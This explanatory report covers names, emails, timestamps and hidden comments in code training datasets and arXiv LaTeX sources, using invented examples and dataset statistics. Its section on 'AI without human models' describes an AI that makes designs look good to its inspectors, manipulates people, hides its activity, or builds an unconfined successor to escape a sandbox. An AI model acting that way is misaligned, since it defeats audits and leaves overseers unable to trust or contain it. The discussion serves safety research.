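# Personal information and author traces in code repositories and scientific paper corpora

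## Why does it matter who is named in code and papers used to train AI?

Source code and scientific papers are an important part of the very large text collections that developers use to train language models. These files contain their authors' names and email addresses, the times when people saved changes, acknowledgments of colleagues, and remarks that nobody meant to publish. Data that points to a particular person is usually called personally identifiable information (PII). In code datasets, the term also covers passwords, access keys and IP addresses. "Author trace" is a wider term for anything in a file or its metadata that shows who made it or how, whether or not it names the person.

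Names in code and papers matter partly because of the privacy of the people named and partly because of AI safety. Some safety researchers have proposed building powerful technical systems that know as little as possible about human beings. A corpus of only code and papers seems like the obvious training set for such a system, but how much the system would learn about people depends on how much information about the authors remains in the corpus.

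### How a model learns from a corpus

A language model is a neural network: a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training repeats one exercise. The training software takes a passage from the corpus, computes the model's probabilities at each position, compares them with the token that really comes next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real token becomes likelier. Written out, training minimises

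L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. Nothing in the formula separates a program from the name above it. If a file begins "Copyright (c) 2019 Mirela", the surname that follows counts towards L on the same terms as a closing bracket does.

A from-scratch domain model starts with random weights and trains only on data from one technical field, so any information it has about people came from that data. An initialised model starts from the weights of a general language model already trained on web pages, novels and news, so it may also contain information about people from those sources. Further training on code does not reliably remove that information. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about unsafe content, arguing that such patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining,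 the long first stage of training. When an initialised code model completes the name of a famous programmer, the answer alone does not show whether the model learned it from repositories or from an encyclopaedia.

### Three invented records

Everything in the examples below is fictitious. The first is a short source file in the Python language.

```
# Copyright (c) 2019 Mirela Vosk <mirela.vosk@example.org>
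# SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT

# TODO(jtannick): Tobias says the sensor drifts after lunch
CACHE = "/home/mvosk/thesis/cache"  # sorry, only works on my laptop

def mean_drift(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

The file has a name and an address in its copyright header. Further down, it contains a colleague's handle, a third person's first name, and a folder path that shows Vosk's login name and that she was writing a thesis. Public datasets such as The Stack, a series of source-code collections for training code models, include files like this.

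Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that stores each saved change to a project as a "commit". A raw commit looks like this:

```
tree 9f2c41d07be6a83512c0de7745fa90b1638e2d4c
parent 3a70be19c4d25f860e91a7b36c58d20fb7e4139a
author Mirela Vosk <mirela.vosk@example.org> 1552084920 +0100
committer Jory Tannick <jory@example.com> 1552279500 +0530

Fix drift average for empty files

Sorry for the late push, Leo has been ill all week.
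```

The tree line identifies a snapshot of the project's files, and the parent line identifies the previous commit. Git's documentation lists the other fields as the author's name, email and date, and the committer's name, email and time of commit. The author wrote the change, and the committer entered it into the repository. One person can be both, and the two times can still differ. In an example commit from Packt, a publisher of programming books, the placeholder "John Doe" is both author and committer, with times about two hours apart. A free-text message follows the headers. Git adds other lines, such as a cryptographic signature, only in special cases.

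Git's *Date Formats* defines the long numbers as seconds since the Unix epoch (the start of 1970), followed by the offset from Coordinated Universal Time. Vosk's number converts to 23:42 on Friday 8 March 2019, in a time zone that fits central Europe in winter. Tannick's converts to a Monday morning in Indian time.

Some personal information enters a repository without anyone typing it. According to an older edition of Git's manual, if the user hasn't set a name or email, Git uses the computer's user name and the hostname for outgoing mail. Personal information is also awkward to remove, because Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's text, including the parent's identifier. Correcting one email address therefore changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit that descends from it.

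Mathematicians and physicists mostly write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the source files contain information that doesn't appear on the printed page.

```
\author{Mirela Vosk\thanks{mirela.vosk@example.org} \\
  Institute of Thermometry, University of Northmere}

% JT: referee 2 is obviously Harbin. Cite him and he'll let it through

\section*{Acknowledgements}
We thank Tobias Renn for the loan of the sensor. M.V. thanks
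her mother for looking after Leo during the final measurements.
```

LaTeX ignores whatever follows a percent sign, so a remark about a referee written there never appears in the finished paper. Authors who submit their source files to a preprint archive also submit the remark, unless they delete it first.

### What a model could acquire

A model trained on these records might store a fact about Vosk. If it did, it would complete her surname and address when given the opening of her copyright line. This is memorisation, the ability to reproduce a particular string from the training data. The basic test is to supply the beginning of the string and see whether the model produces the rest.

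A model might also learn to recognise Vosk from her coding style. Programmers differ in how they name variables, break lines and word comments, and identifying authors from such habits is called stylometry. The model could then match an unsigned file to her other work even if it had not stored her address.

General knowledge of how people behave is different because it isn't tied to any particular person. Across a very large number of commit messages, people regularly apologise for late work, mention that their children are ill, blame the sensor, and flatter referees. Each of these patterns makes the next token a little easier to predict, so the training objective favours a model that captures it.

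Redaction, which replaces a detected item with a placeholder such as `<NAME>`, affects these very unevenly. A detector such as StarPII, which marks names, emails, keys, passwords and IP addresses in code, can keep Vosk's address out of the training data wherever it detects it, but her layout and phrasing stay. A model also learns as much about people in general from "Sorry for the late push, `<NAME>` has been ill all week" as it would from the original sentence.

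### The people in the record

Vosk put her address in the file so that users could write to her about faults, not so that a chatbot could give it to a stranger. Her address was already public and any search engine could find it, which is a reasonable point in the chatbot's defence. That defence is much weaker for the others, because Harbin does not know that the comment exists, and Leo's illness is health information about a child who has never opened a repository.

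Vosk can delete her repository, but that won't change the weights of a model that has already trained on a copy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its work on harmful information that "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, can struggle to eliminate the content without damaging other abilities. That evidence concerns hazardous subject matter, and a single email address may be easier or harder to remove.

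### The case for AI without human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute respectively, state the safety concern most fully in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. By "human models" they mean whatever a system learns in order to represent human preferences, or to predict or imitate human thought and behaviour. Much safety research tries to build such models so that an AI can work out what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more work on systems that don't use them.

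Their leading reason is the loss of independent audits. Suppose an advanced AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has a model of what inspectors approve of, part of its effort may have gone into looking good. Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "it looks good":

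P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good (P(G) = 0.5) and that 90 per cent of good designs pass inspection (P(L | G) = 0.9). If one bad design in ten also passes, a design that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system can make eight bad designs in ten look fine, that chance drops to about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance before inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who reject visibly flawed designs and rebuild the system are selecting for flaws they cannot see.

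Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a programming error can be worse in a system that represents human values than in one that solves puzzles. For example, a flipped sign could make the machine pursue the opposite of what people want. Accurate knowledge of human psychology makes it much easier for a system to manipulate people, including by hiding its own activity. And if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten the things it cares about. The essay puts less weight on two other worries. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Predicting goal-directed humans might also produce goal-directed subsystems inside the machine, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

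A 2020 proposal called STEM AI, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, applies the idea to training. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that its computations involve nothing outside those problems. Such a system might still be able to fold proteins or design nanotechnology, but it would be far less able to deceive its operators.

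By 2021 the argument for the approach relied more on oversight. Supervisors might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but telling whether it is using a model of people honestly or manipulatively looks much harder, because the same knowledge serves both uses. Banning all reasoning about people would at least set a limit that someone can check.

### Objections

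Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties. It is unclear how to put such a system to good use, since people would have to translate vague wishes into exact tasks without help from a machine that understands wishes. Competing systems that copy human thinking may also simply perform better. Critics have stressed this second problem, arguing that learning to reason from human examples takes far fewer resources than rediscovering reasoning through something like an evolutionary search, and that such a search could produce a mind that is harder to understand. Few developers would accept so large a disadvantage for the sake of safety.

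Oversight also causes trouble here, because supervisors who grade a system's method as well as its answer give it information about how they think. Without such grading, the system may reach correct answers by methods nobody would have approved.

Keeping an AI system ignorant of people may offer protection if the system is only somewhat more capable than its makers. But a vastly more capable system with its own goals would have reason to study the humans who control the resources around it, and could probably do so quickly. Safety that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system is security through obscurity. STEM AI also has other weaknesses. A model confined to its sandbox might build a second model that is not confined, and a system that never thinks about people cannot help align its successors with them.

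These objections are strong reasons not to rely on AI's ignorance of humans as a complete safety plan. But they are compatible with a more modest view, which sceptics have also accepted, that other things being equal, it is better to apply powerful systems to physics than to marketing.

### Does "technical data only" deliver the ignorance?

Filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning a subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, his team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, and those trained on filtered data scored nearly at chance on questions about biological risk, with no notable loss of general knowledge.

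According to a summary in RealKM (2025), a knowledge-management magazine, *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) showed in experiments on a synthetic task that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because some skills build on others. A developer who cuts a corpus down to its technical content may therefore lose some of the model's technical ability too, although the experiments do not show that learning physics requires knowledge of people.

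Author traces are harder to filter out of training data than information about dangerous pathogens. A classifier can drop whole documents about pathogens, but dropping the commit that contains Vosk's apology would also remove her bug fix. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. But someone must first decide which tokens are about people, and that is often unclear in a TODO note or a variable name.

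Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw the general problem when they observed that even a puzzle reveals a little about whoever designed it. They contrast text and video made by humans with safer training sources, such as a virtual environment that software generates by rule. Code and papers are also made by humans. STEM AI calls for abstract problems, but the existing corpora record particular people working on problems, including their deadlines and quarrels.

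A model that reproduces no one's name or address could still predict rather well what a tired programmer will write to a colleague. That would count as a failure for STEM AI, which aims to keep models ignorant of people. To find out how much a model learns about people from code and papers, researchers need domain models trained from scratch, since one initialised from a general model may have picked up that knowledge from novels.

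## What do source-code datasets record about the people who wrote the code?

Public code repositories contain personal information in almost every kind of file, and the people who compile a training dataset decide which kinds to keep. The best-documented collection is The Stack. BigCode, an open collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published the first version in 2022 and the second in 2024, and Hugging Face published the third in 2026. BigCode trained its StarCoder models on the first two versions and described the training data in detail, so outsiders can work out which traces of a programmer reach the models.

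### Where people appear in a repository

Vosk's invented source file named people in its licence header (the copyright and licence lines at the top) and in its comments. Many files also have an author tag, a comment such as `@author` followed by a name, and a file that several people have maintained may have several tags. Programmers use the README, a project's front page, to introduce themselves, thank people who helped and link to their profiles on other sites. They usually write it in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and links.

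Configuration files hold some of the same information in a form that software can read. A package description for Mirela Vosk's invented project might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "sensor-drift",
  "author": "Mirela Vosk <mirela.vosk@example.org>",
  "contributors": ["Jory Tannick", "Tobias Renn"],
  "repository": "code.example.org/mvosk/sensor-drift"
}
```

Test data is harder to judge. Software that handles personal records needs sample records for testing, and a reader can't always tell whether the programmer made up "Tobias Renn, born 4 May 1981" or copied the entry from a real customer list. Programmers also leave working passwords and access keys in test and configuration files by mistake.

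A Jupyter notebook stores text, code and the code's output in one file. If a programmer loads a table of volunteers and displays the first five rows, the notebook saves those five people's records. If the code fails, the saved error message often includes a full folder path containing the programmer's login name.

A repository's address can identify its owner even when none of its files do. On GitHub, the website that hosts most public code, the address contains the owner's handle followed by the project's name. Programmers also do much of their communicating outside the files. Commit messages are part of Git's history, and longer discussions take place on GitHub in issues, threads for reporting faults and requesting features, and in pull requests, where someone proposes a change and others review it.

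### Three versions of The Stack

BigCode began the first version of The Stack with about 220 million repository names from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. BigCode downloaded 92 terabytes (TB) of files, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*. Selecting file types for 30 programming languages reduced this to 28 TB. Keeping only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, left 3 TB, and removing near-duplicates halved that.

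BigCode's *Datasets* lists two further releases of version 1. The first expanded the collection to 358 languages and 193 licences. The second removed some malicious files and the code of developers who had opted out of the dataset. Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data.

The dataset page for Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a far larger collection, and the company compares the three versions as follows.

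| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Taken from | GitHub | Software Heritage archive | GitHub |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Without near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training subset (tokens) | about 200 billion | about 550 billion | about 4.9 trillion |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built version 2 of The Stack from the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch, as held by Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of the world's source code. They also included files with no licence, as version 3 does. This adds work by people, such as students uploading homework, who may never have considered that strangers could reuse their code, as someone who attaches a permissive licence has. Of the ten repositories in Hugging Face's preview of version 3, nine have fewer than 20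 commits, and several look like personal portfolios or practice exercises. Ten repositories are weak evidence, but the training subset covers 173 million, and most of those can't be well-known projects with professional maintainers.

Version 3 contains only source code and notebooks. Hugging Face downloaded a single snapshot of each repository, without its Git history, and left out the issues, pull requests, documentation and scientific papers that accompanied version 2. Training data drawn from version 3 alone would include no commit messages or conversations between programmers, except those copied into files such as changelogs. These omissions help a developer who wants a model to know little about people, although comments, READMEs and licence headers remain.

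Version 3 keeps some information about the people behind each repository. Every entry has the repository's path, which includes the owner's handle, along with the repository's creation date, the number of commits, and a time for each file. It also has the identifier of the commit the snapshot came from. While the repository stays online, anyone can use the path and identifier to open that commit on GitHub and see who made it.

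Hugging Face publishes version 3 in two editions. For the training edition, it redacted the files with the StarPII detector and removed saved output from notebooks. The full edition has the raw text, including notebook output, and Hugging Face warns users that it may contain credentials and other personal data. Both editions list files by repository and path, so a reader can look up the original text behind a placeholder. The redaction therefore limits what a model learns from the training edition but does very little to keep personal information from human readers.

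*Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the release, points out that by 2025 AI models were writing, or helping to write, a substantial amount of the code on GitHub. Because version 3 has a recent cutoff, an apologetic comment in it may have no human author.

### What StarCoder trained on

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, give the full make-up of the data for the first StarCoder models. They selected 86 languages from version 1 and added issues, commits and notebooks, for a total of about 306 million files and 816 gigabytes (GB). Some of the larger sources, with the three that contain the most human prose, were:

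| Source | Items | Volume used | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 20.1 million | 86.9 GB | 11.3% |
| Markdown | 21.0 million | 74.9 GB | 9.8% |
| JavaScript | 19.5 million | 64.7 GB | 8.4% |
| Python | 12.9 million | 60.4 GB | 7.9% |
| GitHub issues | about 30.9 million | 54.4 GB | 7.1% |
| C | 8.5 million | 53.9 GB | 7.0% |
| Git commits | 7.7 million | 32.0 GB | 4.2% |
| Jupyter notebooks | 1.6 million | 13.1 GB | 1.7% |

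Markdown, issues and commits make up about 21 per cent of the mix, which is a fair rough estimate of the share of material in which people mainly address other people. The share of prose is smaller, because Markdown files contain code samples and most of a commit record is code. But the other 79 per cent also contains programmers' comments, which can include complaints about colleagues.

An issue is a series of events, each with a username, a message, a date and an action such as opening, commenting on or closing the issue. Suppose `mvosk` reports a fault late on a Friday, `jtannick` replies on Monday morning, and `mvosk` closes the issue within the hour. Across thousands of issues, such records would show who answers whom, how quickly, and when each person works.

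Li and colleagues filtered this data before training StarCoder on it. They removed comments by bots, issues with messages under 200 characters, and non-English threads, and mostly kept conversations between two or more people. They then pseudonymised the participants by replacing each username with a counter such as `username_1`, which stays the same throughout one conversation. The model can learn that the person who reported a fault later apologised for the confusion, but it can't use the labels to link that person to another thread. The template for the finished text has fields for the title, the comments and a marker that the issue is closed, but no field for dates.

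Commits lost even more of their metadata. Li and colleagues started with about 4 TB of commits that each changed a single file, took half of them at random, and filtered out automatic commits and those without a message. Each training example consisted of the code before the change, the message, and the code after it. If Vosk's fictional commit had passed the filters, the training example would have included her bug fix and the remark that Leo had been ill, but not the author and committer lines.

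Another filter probably reduced personal information too, by removing a large number of sample customers and contributor lists. To avoid spending computing power on memorising data files, the team cut JSON, a common format for configuration and test data, from 338 GB to 5.6 GB and then sampled it as if it were 1 GB. However, they added some personal information by placing the repository's name in front of one code file in five. For StarCoder2, the second generation, Lozhkov and colleagues added the repository's name and the file paths only half of the time, so that the model could also work without them.

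StarCoder2's training data also included more conversation. The largest model, with 15 billion parameters, was trained on 913 billion distinct tokens, about 85 per cent of them from source files. The rest included 20 billion tokens of pull requests, 11 billion of issues and 10 billion of questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A pull request is an unusually full record of people negotiating, with the proposal, the reviewers' line-by-line objections, their approval or rejection, and the revised code. Lozhkov and colleagues collected about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million.

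They also added notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. They were able to download the dataset that the notebook analysed for 8.6 per cent of the notebooks, and they put four sample rows from each dataset into the training text, so if a dataset was about people, the text included records of four of them.

StarCoder2's training data affects how well each version can test what a model learns from code alone. The 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions started from random weights but also trained on English Wikipedia, so they could have learned about people there. The 3-billion-parameter version is a better test because its training data left out Wikipedia and scientific papers. The original StarCoderBase is better still because it trained only on GitHub material.

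### The BigCode annotated sample

To train a detector, BigCode needed examples of personal information marked by humans. *SantaCoder* (2023), an earlier BigCode project, used 400 files selected from 4,000 because they were likely to contain such information. For StarCoder, Li and colleagues hired 1,399 crowd-workers from 35 countries to annotate 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. The workers marked 22,950 items. For names, email addresses and usernames, they also noted whether the item was in a licence header, was a placeholder such as "John Doe", or was neither.

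The researchers then re-read 300 files to check the annotators' work. In the table, recall is the share of real items that the annotators found, and precision is the share of their marks that were correct.

| Type | Total | In licence header | Placeholder | Elsewhere | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 10,018 | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 | 99% | 97% |
| Name | 5,900 | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 | 89% | 94% |
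| IP address | 2,526 | – | – | – | 85% | 97% |
| ID | 1,702 | – | – | – | 53% | 51% |
| Username | 1,611 | 503 | 328 | 780 | 74% | 86% |
| Password | 598 | – | – | – | 91% | 86% |
| Key | 308 | – | – | – | 91% | 78% |
| Ambiguous | 287 | – | – | – | – | – |

The page for BigCode's *PII dataset* lists the same percentages with the two column headings swapped, so it is uncertain which order is correct. Either way, the annotators identified email addresses well and IDs poorly, and the team then excluded IDs from the detector's training. The annotators' performance on usernames was in between, perhaps because a short handle in a folder path or web link looks much like any other word.

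Licence headers account for 3,105 of the 5,900 names (about 53 per cent) and 3,141 of the 10,018 email addresses (about 31 per cent). The people named in them signed their work on purpose, and their licences often require others to keep the credit. Li and colleagues thought that header details might not need masking, but their detector could not reliably tell a header from other contexts. Another 42 per cent of the names were neither in headers nor placeholders, a group that would include people like Vosk's colleague Tobias, who is named in her comment without having signed anything.

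### Why the sample is not a census

The 12,000 files contain 22,950 items, an average of almost two per file, but they are not a representative sample of The Stack. To get enough examples of rare items such as keys, Li and colleagues chose 7,100 of the files with software that searches for secrets, email addresses and IP addresses, and picked the other 5,100 at random. This inflates the count for everything the software searched for, and probably changes the balance between types, since it searched for addresses but not names. Short files add a further bias, because a licence header takes up a larger part of a 50-line file than of a 1,000-line one. The percentages for headers in The Stack as a whole could therefore differ considerably from those in this sample.

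The published totals combine files the team chose at random with files it chose in other ways, but a field in the dataset marks the random ones. Anyone BigCode allows to use the data could get a much better estimate by counting the items in those files alone.

A corpus-wide estimate does exist for some types. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten training corpora for strings shaped like email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. For each corpus they checked up to 100 matches of each type by hand, and multiplied the number of matches by the share that were real. In The Stack, which had about 545 million files, they found 8.17 million apparent email addresses, of which 53 per cent were real:

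8.17 million × 0.53 ≈ 4.3 million email addresses

The same method gives about 4.5 million IP addresses and 45 million phone numbers. Only 9 per cent of the phone number matches checked were real, so a few misjudged examples would change that total by millions. Code contains many strings that look like personal data, such as package names with an @ sign before the version number.

The estimate is about one email address per 126 files, while the annotated sample has 0.83 per file, roughly a hundred times as many. Selection could explain most of the difference, because a program picked 7,100 of the sample's files that seemed to contain personal data. If the other 5,100 files, which were chosen at random, had one address per 126 files, they would contribute only about 40 of the sample's 10,018 addresses. The selected files would then need about 1.4 each, which is plausible given how they were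 chosen.

The estimate of 4.3 million from Elazar and colleagues may also be too low, so it is best read as a rough lower estimate. They say they could not measure recall, and their search pattern does not suit code very well. It seems to allow no more than one bracket, comma or semicolon between an address and the next space, so it would miss the address in `notify("mirela.vosk@example.org");`.

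The Stack has about 3 email addresses per million tokens, while RedPajama, a general collection made up largely of web text, has about 34. Code seems to contain far fewer contact details per token than ordinary web text, though the weak recall may account for part of that gap.

Elazar and colleagues did not count names, which have no fixed format that a search pattern could match. Names are the most obvious personal information in code, yet no comparable estimate for them appears to exist. In version 3, the most common personal identifier may well be the handle in the repository path, because all 173 million repositories in the training edition have an owner, although some owners are organisations.

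### Whole archives and people with several identities

The archives behind a dataset still record the authors it leaves out. Software Heritage links each file to the directories and commits that contain it. World of Code, a research archive with more than 20 billion file versions, makes similar links across nearly all public repositories. *Cracks in The Stack*, by Jahanshahi and Mockus, uses World of Code to trace the history of version 2 of The Stack. As with commits, Git computes a file version's identifier from its contents, so the same text has the same identifier wherever it occurs. The researchers took the identifiers of about 583 million distinct files in The Stack and looked them up in World of Code, which links each one to the commits that created or changed it, and so to an author, a time and a message.

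Researchers looking for bugs and licence problems found that 17 per cent of the files had newer versions elsewhere. The same lookup would reveal who wrote files that BigCode had published without commit metadata. It would work much less well on redacted text alone, since changing one name changes the identifier, but The Stack's records include the repository path or the original identifier.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that The Stack sometimes attributes a file to the wrong repository, because programmers copy each other's files. A handle in a path therefore identifies the person who published a copy, who may not have written any of it. Version 3 could make this worse for popular copies, because when several repositories contain nearly the same file, Hugging Face keeps the one from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), regardless of who wrote the file first.

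Counting the people in such an archive is difficult even with complete histories. Git records whatever name and address each computer supplies, so one programmer can leave several identities over a few years:

```
Mirela Vosk <mirela.vosk@example.org>
mvosk <mvosk@thermo-lab.example.org>
M. Vosk <vosk@example.com>
root <root@localhost>
```

Counting distinct author lines would count Vosk as four people. Merging identities that share a name would fix some of these cases, but it would also combine her with any other Mirela Vosk. Thousands of unrelated people may also have committed as `root` from machines they never configured. World of Code's maintainers try to group the aliases that belong to one person, and Jahanshahi and Mockus list this among the hard problems of working with the archive. A raw author total from Software Heritage or World of Code therefore counts identities, which could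 far outnumber the people who wrote the code. It also leaves out people who are only mentioned in the code and comments.

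## What do scientific papers and their source files reveal, and how much of it reaches a model?

Scientific papers name people more openly than source code does. The author block on a paper's first page lists the people who wrote it, the universities or companies they work for, and usually an email address for at least one of them. Scientists want this public because it earns them credit and lets readers contact them. In Mirela Vosk's invented paper, the block gives her name, email address and post at the fictitious University of Northmere.

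A paper also names people who did not write it. The bibliography may list hundreds of other researchers, and the text discusses some by name. Many journals ask the authors to state who did which part of the work, in sentences such as "M.V. built the sensor and J.T. analysed the readings". Anyone can match those initials to the names on the first page.

In case reports, doctors describe one patient's unusual illness. They leave out the patient's name, but "a 54-year-old beekeeper from Northmere with a rare heart defect" would be enough for his neighbours to identify him. Software that searches for names and addresses would find very little to remove in that phrase.

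### Whom scientists thank

Towards the end of a paper, the authors thank people and organisations that helped them. *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities* (2023) uses a 1991 definition, under which acknowledgements name people whose special intellectual or technical contribution was not large enough for authorship. The study trained software to mark six kinds of item in these texts: funding agencies, grant numbers, individuals, universities, companies and a miscellaneous group.

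Funding and equipment can take up much of a paper's acknowledgements. *RedPajama* (2024), the paper on the dataset of that name, lists about twenty companies, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and grant numbers from several American government agencies. It also gives one author's initials beside two Canadian funding programmes, so a reader can work out who received the money.

Counting the individuals takes more effort. Web of Science, a large index of research publications, records funders but not the people whom authors thank, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022). The researchers, who were comparing four scientific fields, had to build their own software to find them. Smirnova (2022), in *Evaluation of Embedding Models for Automatic Extraction and Classification of Acknowledged Entities*, measured how well such software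 works. She used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Her detector scored above 0.9 for both individuals and grant numbers, where 1 is a perfect score. A developer could therefore remove most of the names of thanked people from a training corpus, at least where the acknowledgements have their own section.

Researchers analyse these lists because they show informal collaboration, such as who reads whose drafts and who lends equipment. A language model could pick up the same connections, along with family matters, since the six categories don't distinguish a colleague from a relative. In Vosk's acknowledgements, the software should put Tobias Renn, who lent her the sensor, in the same category as Leo, the child her mother looked after.

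### What authors upload along with a paper

Most readers see a paper as a PDF. On arXiv, the largest archive of preprints (papers that scientists share before formal peer review), they can usually also download the files that produced the PDF. arXiv requires authors who write in LaTeX to submit their source files, and then publishes them. *Scienceography* (2012) was an early study of these files. In papers collected up to April 2011, most mathematicians had submitted a single LaTeX file, while a large majority of computer science papers consisted of several, which left their authors more to tidy up before submitting.

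In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (2026), Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues examined the source files of all 2.7 million arXiv papers that have them, from the archive's launch in 1991 to the end of 2025. These papers make up 93 per cent of those on arXiv. The researchers also collected more than one version of 1.1 million of them.

They looked for files that LaTeX doesn't need to produce the PDF, for metadata inside files (such as the place where someone took a photograph), and for text that never appears in the PDF. Authors can hide text in several ways besides the percent sign, as these invented lines show:

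```
% Tobias thinks this section is padding
\iffalse Ask Jory before we submit this \fi
\newcommand{\jt}[1]{}
\jt{Is this number right? I think M. guessed it}
```

The second line is a condition that is never true, so LaTeX skips its contents. The third line defines a command, `\jt`, that discards whatever is in its brackets, so Jory Tannick can use it to leave notes in the source that don't print. Pennekamp and colleagues wrote software that analyses each file's structure, so it could recognise all of these devices, as well as text outside the body of the document.

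Much hidden text comes from journal and conference templates and reveals nothing about the authors. The researchers therefore excluded any item that occurred in more than two papers and treated the rest as near-unique and probably the authors' own.

| Hidden material | Total found | Papers with near-unique examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded files | 12 million | 25% |
| Metadata entries | 144 million | 56% |
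| Comments | 644 million | 75% |

In all, 88 per cent of papers had near-unique material of at least one kind. A commented-out equation counts towards this figure, and so can the time when someone saved a diagram. The figure therefore mainly shows that few authors clean their files, and should not be read as the share of papers that contain secrets.

Computer science papers had more hidden material than other papers, and computer security papers had more still, even though security researchers presumably know the risks better than most. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that security researchers' source files may simply be more elaborate.

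### What the comments contain

The filter left 114 million near-unique comments, too many for people to read. Pennekamp and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to sort comments into six categories. They ran it on their own machines so no outside company would receive the text.

| Category | Share of comments | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Academic text, such as discarded paragraphs | 44% | 76% |
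| LaTeX markup, such as disabled tables | 30% | 92% |
| Notes on the bibliography | 9.1% | 62% |
| Conversation between authors | 7.9% | 72% |
| Formatting aids | 1.7% | 64% |
| To-do items | 0.98% | 44% |

The last column probably covers only papers with comments to classify. It can't cover all 2.7 million papers, since only 75 per cent of those have any near-unique comment.

Most of this material is discarded draft text. But if the 7.9 per cent rate holds across all 114 million comments, arXiv has published about 9 million informal remarks between co-authors. Some criticise the writing, and others discuss how best to present the work. In a few of the to-do items the researchers read, authors admitted weaknesses in their methods that the published text does not mention.

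The model also flagged 7.0 per cent of comments as sensitive, a label that covered personal details, opinions about reviewers, discussions between authors, and passwords. On 500 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the model achieved an average F1 score of 0.83 for the six categories, but only 0.71 for sensitivity. Using bootstrapping, which redraws a sample thousands of times to see how much a result varies, the researchers estimated that at least 3.6 per cent of comments are sensitive, or about 4 million of the 114 million. They warn that people differ widely over what they consider sensitive, so another team could have labelled the 500 comments differently.

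### Locations, working hours and contact details

The metadata contains information that authors never typed. After excluding anything a reader could find in the PDF, Pennekamp and colleagues found usernames in 11 per cent of papers, email addresses in 2.9 per cent, and GPS coordinates in about 0.3 per cent (7,326 papers).

Of those papers, 2,238 contained more than one location. In 235 of them, the locations were 0.3 to 50 kilometres apart, which is a reasonable commuting distance. The researchers looked up the locations in ten of these 235 papers, chosen at random, and nine included both research buildings and residential areas. An author who photographed equipment at work and handwritten notes at home may therefore have published the location of both places.

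File timestamps show when people work. In 72 per cent of papers, the authors had changed a file within an hour of submitting, and in 35 per cent within five minutes.

The researchers found 74 complete Git repositories, with their editing histories, among the files authors had uploaded. Bibliography databases were far more common. Many authors use one large database for years and upload all of it with each paper, including their private notes. About 29 million bibliography entries, across 150,000 papers, contained notes, file paths, dates or the owner's ratings of other people's papers.

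Unused conference templates may also reveal rejections. In a sample of 115 papers with a leftover template from USENIX, which organises computer science conferences, 77 per cent had appeared at venues that don't use that template. Many of their authors had probably submitted to a USENIX conference first, although the researchers say they can't be certain and that the sample isn't representative.

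Links in a paper's source files can expose people who had no part in writing it. Pennekamp and colleagues found 1,119 links to Google Docs that anyone could read and 699 that anyone could edit. At least 200 led to sensitive material, such as referee reports and meeting minutes. In 18 cases, the researchers could access data about survey participants.

The team also searched all the text, printed and hidden, for strings shaped like email addresses. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that between 5.8 and 7.0 million were real. That is more than two per paper, compared with an estimated one per 126 files in The Stack. The comparison is rough, since one paper can have many files and authors print their addresses on purpose. Even so, papers appear to be a much richer source of contact details than code.

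### Why smaller studies give lower figures

Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, drew a random sample of 100,000 arXiv papers and also used Qwen2.5-72B to search the comments. It flagged 9,926 papers, just under 10 per cent:

| Type of finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 6,984 |
| Peer review | 3,386 |
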